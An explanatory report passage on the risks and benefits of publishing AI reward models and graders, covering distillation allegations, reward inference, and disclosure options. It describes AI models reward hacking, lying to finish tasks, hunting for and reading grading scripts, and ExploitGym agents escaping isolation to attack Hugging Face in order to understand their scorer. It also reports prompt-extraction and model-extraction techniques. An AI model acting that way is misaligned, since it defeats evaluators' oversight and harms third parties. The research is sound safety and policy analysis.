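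Llama wasn't trained from Gemma, so this "reward" describes a difference that mostly existed before either company's preference training. An outsider who compared a trained model with the wrong base model would get an equally tidy list and could easily mistake it for the developer's priorities.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward from its actions. *Insights from the Inverse*, which first appeared in 2024, applied this to two very small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make the models less toxic, then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. They treated non-toxic text from the trained model as good examples and toxic text from the original model as bad ones, and searched for a reward function that separated the two by the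 widest margin.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tested the rewards it recovered from two models by using them to classify text as toxic or non-toxic. The reward from the smaller model was right 84.15% of the time and the one from the larger model 88.52%, slightly better than the original scorer.

These figures are weaker evidence that the hidden reward was copied. The researchers already knew that it concerned toxicity, and they sorted the outputs by toxicity before they started. An outsider studying a commercial chatbot wouldn't know which of its many behaviours came from the reward. A recovered reward that classifies text better than the original also can't be an exact copy of it. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can reveal one broad goal when the investigator knows roughly what to look for.

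Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied several ways to learn a reward, including from expert demonstrations and from comparisons. They found that many reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. Researchers call such a reward partially identifiable. The scale and offset in the one-word example are simple cases of this ambiguity.

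Skalse and colleagues also analyse how much this ambiguity matters for particular uses of the reward. The unknown offset doesn't matter to a rival that wants to train a model, and the unknown scale matters little, since the rival has to tune the strength of the KL penalty anyway. Someone trying to establish what a company's raters believed has a harder problem, because the models don't determine the size of a preference or the split between different signals.

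A rival would also need the implicit reward to work on text unlike anything either model normally writes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) starts from the premise that language models make poor implicit reward models, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to replace a purpose-built reward model with a pair of language models.

### How much does each kind of access allow?

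The calculation needs the probability that each model gives to the same response, so it depends on what the developer releases.

| What outsiders have | What they can calculate |
|---|---|
| Weights of the base model and the trained model | The implicit reward of any response, up to scale and offset |
| Weights of the trained model only | Its probabilities, but not which of them training changed |
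| An interface that returns the likeliest tokens with their probabilities | The implicit reward of a few short answers, if the base model is public |
| An interface that returns only text | Rough frequencies of short answers, and general habits such as length or refusal rate |

Sampling a model's responses repeatedly is a poor substitute for seeing its output probabilities. If a chatbot gives a certain one-word answer 1% of the time, an outsider needs about 9,900 responses to estimate that rate with a typical error of a tenth of its value. This doesn't work for longer answers. If each token in a 100-token reply has a 50% chance of coming next, the chance of the exact reply is less than one in 10³⁰, so the outsider will almost certainly never see it twice.

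An outsider could still compare a closed chatbot's habits before and after an update, for example by counting how often its answers open with a compliment. But the company that runs the chatbot rarely sells access to its base model, so the outsider usually can't tell which habits came from training against a scorer and which the base model already had.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra release allows an unusually direct test because the base model, trained model and reward model are all available. A researcher could score the same responses with the reward model and the implicit reward, and see how closely the scores agree. Any disagreement would partly reflect NVIDIA's use of other scorers and of specialist models as teachers, so a poor match wouldn't prove that the method had failed.

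### The chat model as a grader for hire

A rival that can't calculate a closed developer's reward can simply send the developer's chatbot a question, an answer and a rubric, and ask for a score. Many legitimate customers do the same. The HealthBench training experiments, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for grading. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek's case differs because DeepSeek was a competitor that Anthropic's terms prohibited from using Claude this way.

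On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. Anthropic said DeepSeek's campaign targeted reasoning, politically safe answers to questions that China censors, and rubric-based grading that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

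Anthropic gave no breakdown, so anywhere from a small fraction to most of the 150,000 exchanges could have been grading tasks. If all of them were, they would have covered about two and a half times as many responses as the 60,000 in the Princeton researchers' full training run on small models. They would also have been enough to train a separate reward model, since Skywork's first public data set had only about 80,000 pairs. Training a large commercial model would take far more exchanges if Claude scored every response directly.

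Claude's grades would also have revealed little about Anthropic's own scorers, because Claude would have been applying rubrics that DeepSeek wrote. Where a rubric was vague, Claude would have relied on judgement shaped by Anthropic's training, so its grades would have reflected some of Anthropic's preferences, but they would not have directly shown DeepSeek how Anthropic weights its criteria.

### What is the evidence?

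Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. For DeepSeek, it describes synchronised traffic across accounts, identical patterns and shared payment methods, and says it used the metadata to trace the activity to specific researchers at the company. Its post does not reproduce this evidence.

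Even if the attribution is right, Anthropic could see only the requests and Claude's replies, not what DeepSeek did with the scores. DeepSeek might have used them as rewards, as Anthropic says, but it could also have used them to filter training examples, as Moonshot did with rubrics for K2, or to test finished models. Policy analysts have repeated Anthropic's reading. Just Security, for example, describes DeepSeek as "effectively using Claude as a reward model", but its account follows Anthropic's, so it isn't separate confirmation.

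Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The Chinese government has rejected the wider accusations. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called similar claims "pure slander" when the White House made them in April. None of these replies specifically addresses the grading allegation.

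Critics have mostly questioned Anthropic's right to complain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that sceptical commentators online pointed to Anthropic's September 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded to train its models, and to a separate case it faced over Reddit content. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's consistency, but it is irrelevant to whether DeepSeek sent the requests.

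The legal position is a stronger reason for caution. Distillation isn't illegal, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* points out, and Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when Lichtenberg wrote. It bases its complaint on fake accounts, its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it used the allegations to argue for US controls on chip exports.

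Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, alleges that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to judge its models' outputs and to score and filter training data. It also alleges that Zhipu had Claude Opus 4.6 grade another American company's model on cybersecurity problems, and that Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of some answers during a campaign of more than 400,000 requests in 20 days.

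The report attributes over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July to DeepSeek, about 80 times the February total, but describes that campaign as an attempt to capture Claude's reasoning. If these accounts are accurate, several developers have used a competitor's model for its judgement, though most of the activity was aimed at Claude's own answers and reasoning.

### How companies and governments responded

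In February, Anthropic said it had built systems to detect distillation, tightened checks on the account types that fraudsters exploited most, and begun sharing information with other AI companies. By September, it also required some suspicious users to verify their identity, and Claude summarised its reasoning instead of showing it in full. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic said in October that early results showed distillers harvesting 90% to 99% less data. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifiers could block harmless requests, though fewer than 0.1% of them.

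IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI said on 30 September it had also disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI said the campaign involved more than 15,000 users, and it linked a core group to Moonshot.

CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026) cites interviews by the Chinese technology site 36Kr in which Chinese researchers said that, under the restrictions, data they could once collect in a single attempt now took as many as ten. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are recruiting specialists to write questions and training data, paying for some of the expertise they might otherwise have taken from a chatbot.

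These defences seem better suited to protecting reasoning than grades. Summarising Claude's reasoning makes a stolen transcript less useful for training, but it doesn't hide a grade, which can be a single number. Grading requests also look like ordinary business use. Blocking the account protects both, if the company can tell a competitor from a customer testing its own product.

US agencies have suggested a measure that could affect grading more. On 8 September, the NSA, FBI and cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of industrial-scale distillation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, for instance by reducing the depth of the model's reasoning.

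A rival training on secretly degraded grades might over-optimise against a weak grader without realising it. But SecureWorld warns that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether their results are also worse than they should be. Researchers who use chatbots as judges would have particular reason to worry.

The advisory followed months of diplomatic pressure. The White House issued a warning in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), and the State Department then sent a cable asking diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, TechRadar reports. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that month that distillation was a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation carried by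 The Straits Times. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitments.

EconoTimes reports that China's commerce ministry called the September claims "groundless and legally unsound". SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents the Chinese government's awareness of the campaigns as an inference and offers no direct evidence that the government directed them.

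### What would publishing the reward model add?

When the base and trained models are both public, a rival can estimate which answers training encouraged, and the reward model mostly adds precision. It scores answers on a single scale, separates one training signal from everything else that changed the model, and takes less compute to run than two language models. It also scores answers that neither model would write, which helps a rival find what the developer prohibits. Its biggest addition may be traces of the preference data, since an estimate from the two public models can't reveal more about those data than the models themselves do.

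If the developer has published only the trained model, publishing the reward model reveals much more, because without it outsiders can't tell trained preferences from the base model's habits. They would still have to allow for values that the reward model inherited from its own base model.

For a closed chatbot, a published reward model would be the first direct numerical evidence of what the company rewards. Its value for training a rival's model depends on which models the rival can already pay to use. A rival with steady access to a strong chatbot can have it grade answers well against any rubric, and can switch to a better grader when the company releases one, while a downloaded reward model stays the same. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

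Nobody can cut off or secretly degrade a downloaded reward model, and using it leaves no account records that could identify particular researchers. As companies get better at blocking competitors, these advantages make any capable scorer that a developer publishes more valuable.

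## What happens when models learn how they are scored?

Publishing a scorer adds text to the web, where developers collect much of the training data for language models. A later model can therefore learn what graders reward before any grader scores its answers. In experiments, training on documents about scoring has changed how models behave, but the researchers used far more text than one published rubric would add. In one study, more realistic later training removed the worst effects.

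### Teaching a model about invented biases

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers wrote documents attributing 52 biases to reward models. They trained a model on these documents, then trained it to exploit some of the biases. The model also exploited biases that the second stage hadn't rewarded. It had learned from the documents what reward models supposedly like, and from the second stage a general habit of doing it.

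The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about its training. Three teams found the hidden objective, using methods that included examining the model's internal representations, attacking it with unusual prompts and searching its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such prompt, which makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal knowledge that the model withholds when answering as an assistant. Barbero and colleagues used nearly the same technique to extract training data from open models.

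Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters, again with 52 biases. The new model's objective was hard to uncover through conversation alone. Automated auditors have also struggled. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator identified the original model's objective 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many copies.

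Sheshadri and colleagues found that models that had learned a behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained it not to confess. With the best tool, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in 83% to 87% of runs on the document-trained models, compared with 58% across all the models. But each document-trained model had learned a single behaviour from 40,000 documents, and a faint influence from ordinary web text would probably be harder to detect.

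### Can documents alone make a model cheat?

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary 2025 study at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, is about reward hacking, which means earning a high reward while defeating the purpose of the request. For example, a model might rewrite the test that checks a program instead of fixing the program. The researchers left out the stage that rewards a model for exploiting biases.

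The researchers generated two large sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude often hacks its rewards and the other a world in which it never does. Neither set included demonstrations of hacking. The table shows how often two models hacked, and how often their private reasoning was about maximising reward.

| | No added documents | "Claude hacks" documents | "Claude never hacks" documents |
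|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, internal model XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The results for two other models were less consistent. The "Claude hacks" documents didn't increase hacking in one, and the "Claude never hacks" documents didn't reduce it in the other. Some of the hacking was mild, such as a product review that exaggerated a phone's features.

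Serious cheating was rare. After simple reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on "Claude hacks" documents tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the model without added documents. More realistic training reduced this rate to about zero, though small increases in milder hacking remained.

That training may not have removed the underlying tendency. In another experiment, the researchers took models that rarely reasoned about reward and trained them with reinforcement learning that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more, but those that had earlier trained on the "Claude hacks" documents reasoned about reward much more often.

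The risk from publication depends partly on the amount of text. Most of the change in hacking came within the first 59 million tokens. A 30,000-token report on a company's graders would have to appear about 2,000 times to reach that amount. The risk is more plausible from the whole body of papers, news articles and forum posts about models gaming their rewards. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* notes that such documents could easily enter pretraining data, or may already have done so. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post, argues that publishing descriptions of AI threats could make models more likely to act them out.

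A rubric differs from the documents in Hu and colleagues' study, because it describes what earns points and not how models behave.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A 2026 experiment came closer to the case of a published rubric. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from the AI safety group Apollo Research and from OpenAI, worked in three steps:

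1. They generated about 4,600 documents, such as fake memos and news articles, describing what the grader prefers, and as many describing the opposite preference of another party, such as OpenAI's leadership.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured the difference in behaviour.

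A model that reads only that graders favour a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumes users like it too. The documents also describe users as preferring the opposite style, to rule out this innocent explanation. A model that then follows the graders is going against what users are said to want.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

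| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For their coding-style tests, the researchers converted each rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. Without this step, a large effect can look small when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. On the log-odds scale, the gap in the promise test is about 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

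The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task made little difference. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying. Publishing a grader that rewards honesty could improve a model like this one, at least while the model expects to be graded, but there would be less reason to trust it with unsupervised work.

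These versions of o3 aren't the one OpenAI released. The researchers also changed the usual training to make the documents' claims influence the model's behaviour more, so a real rubric scattered through pretraining data would probably have less effect. On the open model gpt-oss-120b, previous training in reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. A published scorer may therefore matter most for models that have already learned to game their rewards.

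### The agents that wanted to understand their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing the answers.

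Many agents had impossible tasks because the specified flaw didn't let anyone into the program. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without breaking in, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the shortcut would have earned a passing score.

The agents were mistaken because the published description didn't match the scorer OpenAI was using. Expecting a check discouraged them from submitting shortcut answers, but it also led them to look for ways to deceive the scorer, and that search led to the attack. If OpenAI had published its actual settings, the agents might have submitted the shortcut answers, which would have spoiled the benchmark results but might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

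That is speculation, and the incident doesn't show whether publishing scorers makes such attacks more or less likely. Impossible tasks, long running times and a shared software repository all contributed. ExploitGym's scorer checks whether an agent succeeded at a task, so the incident is only indirect evidence about rubrics for tone or safety. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 transcripts and warned that the agents had made errors, some of which it probably hadn't caught.

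### Why a safety scorer can reward harm

A safety scorer has to recognise harmful responses in order to score them low, so its scores identify the worst responses as well as the best.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how OpenAI ran into this by accident. They were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone, using a reward model trained on human choices. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was to maximise

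average of −r(x, y) − β · KL(trained model ‖ base model)

Training favoured whatever the reward model scored lowest, while the penalty still kept the text close to natural language. Because the instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a run that was going wrong.

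The reward model in this case judged the tone of short pieces of fiction. A modern safety scorer distinguishes many more kinds of harm, so someone who wanted a harmful model could misuse it.

### Does keeping the grader secret help?

Some models try to work out how they are graded even when nobody has told them. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, on tests designed to elicit this behavior. In some tests it looked for the grading script and read it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated during training about what a grader would check. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic's monitoring of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader without saying so.

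Keeping a scorer secret still makes a difference because models can guess wrong about how they are scored. The ExploitGym agents did, and they missed a shortcut that would have worked. Publishing the scorer would give models accurate information, which is harmful if the scorer has a flaw they can exploit but harmless if it rewards what the developer wants.

Publication also lets outsiders find those flaws. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether current reward models favour agreement with the user over accuracy. It used only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a suggestion from the user. Any change in the ranking would therefore come from the suggestion, not from ignorance of the subject. The bias towards agreement was one of those that simple corrections to the model's internal activity couldn't remove, because the model represented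 it in the same way as quality.

This is the stronger argument for openness, but finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it. Even then, the fix doesn't reach copies that others have already downloaded. A paper describing an unfixed bias also adds to the kind of text that Anthropic's researchers had to invent for their 52 biases.

### Filtering, held-out graders and rotation

A publisher can put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in a document about its scorer so that developers can find the document in their training data and remove it. This takes little effort, but it only works if developers filter for the marker, and news reports and summaries usually won't include it. Filtering also doesn't stop a model with web access from reading the document while it works. There is little public evidence on how much filtering changes behaviour. Hu and colleagues' results suggest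 that the benefit would often be small, since later training removed most of the effect.

A held-out grader is a scorer that the developer neither publishes nor trains against. If a model's score on the published rubric keeps rising while its held-out score stalls, the model is probably exploiting the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three stronger models this way and found that a weaker grader was giving undeserved credit. The method fails if both graders miss the same flaws or if the model can predict what the held-out grader rewards. When Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a choice between a grader's preference and the users', it treated the conflict as a test and chose what the users preferred.

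Rotation means replacing the scorer regularly, so that published descriptions go out of date. Gao and colleagues' estimate suggests that fresh reward models reduce over-optimisation, but they didn't study the effect of what a model had read about its scorer. The ExploitGym agents acted on a description that didn't match the real scorer, so an outdated document could still influence a model. If the developer rewords a rubric but keeps the same priorities, the old version remains a good guide to the new one.

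Developers could also add documents meant to counteract the harm. The "Claude never hacks" documents reduced hacking a little, but this approach failed in a harder case. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find weaknesses in their training environments. This was intended to stop a model that learned to hack from misbehaving more broadly, but it didn't.

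Before publishing a scorer, a developer could use Højmark and colleagues' method to measure how strongly its own models respond to claims about graders. The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of these each model was trained to please. In some other settings, the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them, so a small shift in behaviour wouldn't prove that publication was safe.

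## How can a scorer be shared while disclosing less?

Outsiders want a developer's scorer for different reasons, so they need different things from the developer. A regulator who wants to know which behavior a chatbot's training rewards needs to examine the scorer the company actually used, but doesn't need to keep a copy. A researcher repeating a published experiment needs the exact weights or prompts, even if the company never used them to build a product. Another developer who wants to borrow a safety method may need only instructions for building something similar. A company can therefore often meet one of these needs without releasing everything.

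### Arguments for and against release

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) calls for "open or partially-open releases" of reward models. It points out that anyone can probe a closed chatbot and find ways to make it misbehave, even if the company shares nothing about its own tests. Outsiders can't do this with a private reward model, which the company may reuse to train its next chatbot, so a flaw could persist through several products without any outsider finding its source.

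They also suggested that outsiders could test a released reward model by comparing its scores for potentially harmful and neutral texts, searching for strings that score unexpectedly high or low, and checking whether a score changes when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning. One unproven assumption they listed was that a reward model's preferences come only from its preference data. Christian and colleagues later showed that this assumption is wrong, and they could compare ten reward models only because developers had published them.

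Companies withhold information for security and competitive reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, while other information, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. With a scorer, intellectual property and risk-relevant information overlap almost completely, because an auditor would need the same rubric to see what a company rewards that a rival would copy.

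The security argument for secrecy is strong for a grader that specifies which details about weapons count as dangerous, and weak for a rubric that penalises flattery. The commercial argument applies to both, but secrecy hinders a rival less than it might seem if the rival can buy similar rubrics and rent a capable grader. Lambert and colleagues concede that limiting what a reward model encodes may hurt performance in the short term. They don't address how a release would help competitors, which is the objection a company is most likely to raise.

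### Releasing a grader without its policy

The most cautious option is to publish the method with an example policy, as OpenAI did with rule-based rewards in 2024. Other developers can then use the method and researchers can repeat the experiments, but they can't tell from the example whether the company's real policy is sensible.

In October 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a grader that reads its policy when it is used. The model has 120-billion-parameter and 20-billion-parameter versions, both under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) contrasts it with a traditional safety classifier, which learns from thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe and never sees the policy behind the labels. Changing that policy requires retraining the classifier. Anyone who obtains the classifier's weights can also infer the policy by testing borderline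 cases.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the user sends a policy and a piece of text together. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives its decision. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating and change the definition of cheating by editing a paragraph of the policy. The policy isn't in the weights, so a company can publish either one and keep the other private.

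OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding labels that matched the correct judgements of human experts. The company also disclosed that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. Readers can learn more about its priorities from that figure than from most rules.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the published models with others using F1 scores, which balance missed violations against false alarms.

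| Model | Correct under every policy at once | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1 on ToxicChat, a public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the starting model | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

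The first column understates how accurate the models are on any single policy, because a model receives several policies and gets credit only if it labels the text correctly under all of them. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the column is better for comparing models than for judging how reliable any of them is.

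OpenAI kept its better internal tool and the policies it tested with private. The grader it released scores 6 points below the internal tool on the hardest test and matches it on the 2022 data, but rivals can learn almost nothing about OpenAI's rules from it. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the grader's reasoning takes time and computing power.

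Independent results are less encouraging. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading language models and 5 guard models that accept custom policies, and found them "far from reliable". They did especially badly when rules depended on one another or a policy defined new concepts. For example, one rule might ban medical advice except to clinicians, while another removes that exception when the patient is a child. Checking each rule separately helped, which fits OpenAI's earlier finding that graders do better with narrow questions than with a whole policy.

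The separation between weights and policy is also imperfect. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen accepts a custom policy but keeps its own fixed safety categories. Similarly, gpt-oss-safeguard may reflect the judgement of OpenAI's experts. An outsider could test for this by giving the model a vague policy and seeing what it allows and what it flags.

The policy can also leak through the grader's responses, since it is text in a prompt. When OpenAI tested whether users could extract the exact text of a prompt, the larger model resisted 99.3% of the time and the smaller one 86.7%. OpenAI ran these tests on the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, but a company that let the public converse with its grader would take this risk.

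Under this arrangement, a company could give an auditor only its policy, which the auditor could run on the public weights to see how the grader applies it. This works only if the company uses the same weights itself. OpenAI also warns that the grader's written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so it isn't a dependable record of why the grader reached a decision.

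### Publishing a substitute or a retired scorer

A developer can publish a reward model trained only on public or purchased data, as Skywork did with public data. This puts no customer's conversation at risk, and researchers can still run every test that needs weights. They learn only the company's choice of data and base model about the company itself, unless it also trained a product with the reward model, as NVIDIA did. The contract for purchased data may forbid release, so the developer has to settle that with the supplier beforehand.

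Publishing a real scorer after replacing it is more informative. A rival gains less from it than from a current scorer because reward models become outdated, as ArmoRM's weak results in the Princeton experiments suggest.

Delay protects some information less than others. A customer's medical question is as private after three years as on the day she asked it. A safety policy may hardly change between versions, so an old one may reveal much of the current one. Lambert and colleagues' point about reuse also applies, because a company that trains its next reward model from the last one, or on the same comparisons, has not really retired the old model or its data.

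Delaying a scorer's release means researchers find faults too late to fix the chatbot that people were using, but they can still find faults that the next version inherited.

### Protecting the preference data

Some developers can't do without customers' data, because purchased comparisons don't show what their own users want. They could train the reward model with differential privacy, which guarantees that no single record changes the result much. For any two data sets that differ in one record, and any possible outcome S of training,

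P(S with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(S without it)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε at 1, a membership attack can flag used records at most about 2.7 times as often as unused ones, so an attack that wrongly flags 1% of unused records can correctly flag at most 2.7% of used ones. With ε at 8, the factor is almost 3,000, and the guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack. To achieve a given ε, the developer caps how far each record can move the model's parameters and adds random noise to every update. Most methods also allow a tiny probability that the guarantee fails.

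Differential privacy protects individual records but does not hide general tendencies. Suppose a developer wants to publish the share of 10,000 comparisons in which raters chose the shorter answer. At ε = 1, protecting each comparison requires noise of about a hundredth of a percentage point. With 100 comparisons, it requires about one percentage point. An outsider could still learn that the raters liked short answers, and a rival could train on that preference.

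Noise harms the performance of a reward model more than the accuracy of a single percentage, because the model has billions of parameters. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model, entirely with differential privacy in 2025, and it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That severe loss came from pretraining. A reward model should lose less because it starts from a finished language model and learns a much simpler task. How much less is uncertain and probably depends on how many comparisons the developer has.

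Developers also have to decide what counts as one record. If a customer contributed 50 comparisons and the guarantee sets ε = 1 for each, the bound for all of her data is ε = 50, which is effectively no protection. Differentially private training also didn't weaken the membership attack enough on the model trained on OpenAssistant conversations. Feng and colleagues designed that attack to give a practical upper bound on how much a model exposes, and a developer could run a version of it on its own reward model before publishing the weights.

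### Offering scores through a hosted interface

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people submit answers for scoring. Researchers can then test the real scorer, and the developer can limit their use or cut them off. However, people can use the scores they receive to train a copy.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the practice of copying models by querying them back to 2016, when a team copied simple models such as decision trees with a moderate number of queries. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) describes copying text classifiers built on BERT, an early Google language model. Copying often succeeded with fewer queries than the original model had training examples, and extra queries soon added little. Returning only the chosen label, without probabilities, barely reduced the copy's accuracy, so rounding a reward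 model's scores would probably be a weak defence too.

In their experiments on over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues trained small reward models on a larger one's labels, as a copier would, so their results allow a rough estimate of how many pairs a copier would need. Aouad and colleagues' formula implies small returns beyond 30,000 pairs, so that many might be enough for a useful copy.

Comparing 30,000 separate pairs of answers takes 60,000 scores. A copier could get the same number of pairs from 20,000 scores by scoring four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, since four answers form six pairs, though overlapping pairs contain less information than separate ones. At one cent a score, the scores would cost between $200 and $600, compared with at least $30,000 for human raters by Lambert's estimate.

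The true figure could be several times higher, because those researchers controlled both models and chose suitable prompts. A rival might not copy the scorer at all, since the full Princeton training run used only about 60,000 scores, which could have come directly from a hosted scorer.

Limiting queries per account helps less than it seems, because someone copying the scorer can use many accounts. *Caliber* (2026) notes that a provider sees the account, address and timing of every query but can't reliably tell copying from heavy legitimate use. At a limit of 100 scores a day, one account would need 600 days to collect 60,000 scores, but 600 accounts could collect them in a day. Anthropic reported that a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

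A strict query limit would also stop the best audits. Christian and colleagues' token search needs about 128,000 scores for a single question on a Llama-based model, and anyone allowed that many queries could already have copied the scorer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* credits earlier researchers with distinguishing copies that match a model on natural inputs from copies that match it even on adversarial ones. A rival mostly needs the first kind, but an auditor looking for strange preferences needs the original scorer. The sensible solution is to give identified researchers higher limits, which makes the interface a form of auditor access.

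### Giving auditors access

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Each company kept its own graders, so it could judge how the other's models behaved but not how they were trained.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model isn't enough, because problems such as the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access. But the argument is a good one for scorers, since a finished model shows only the combined effect of everything that training rewarded.

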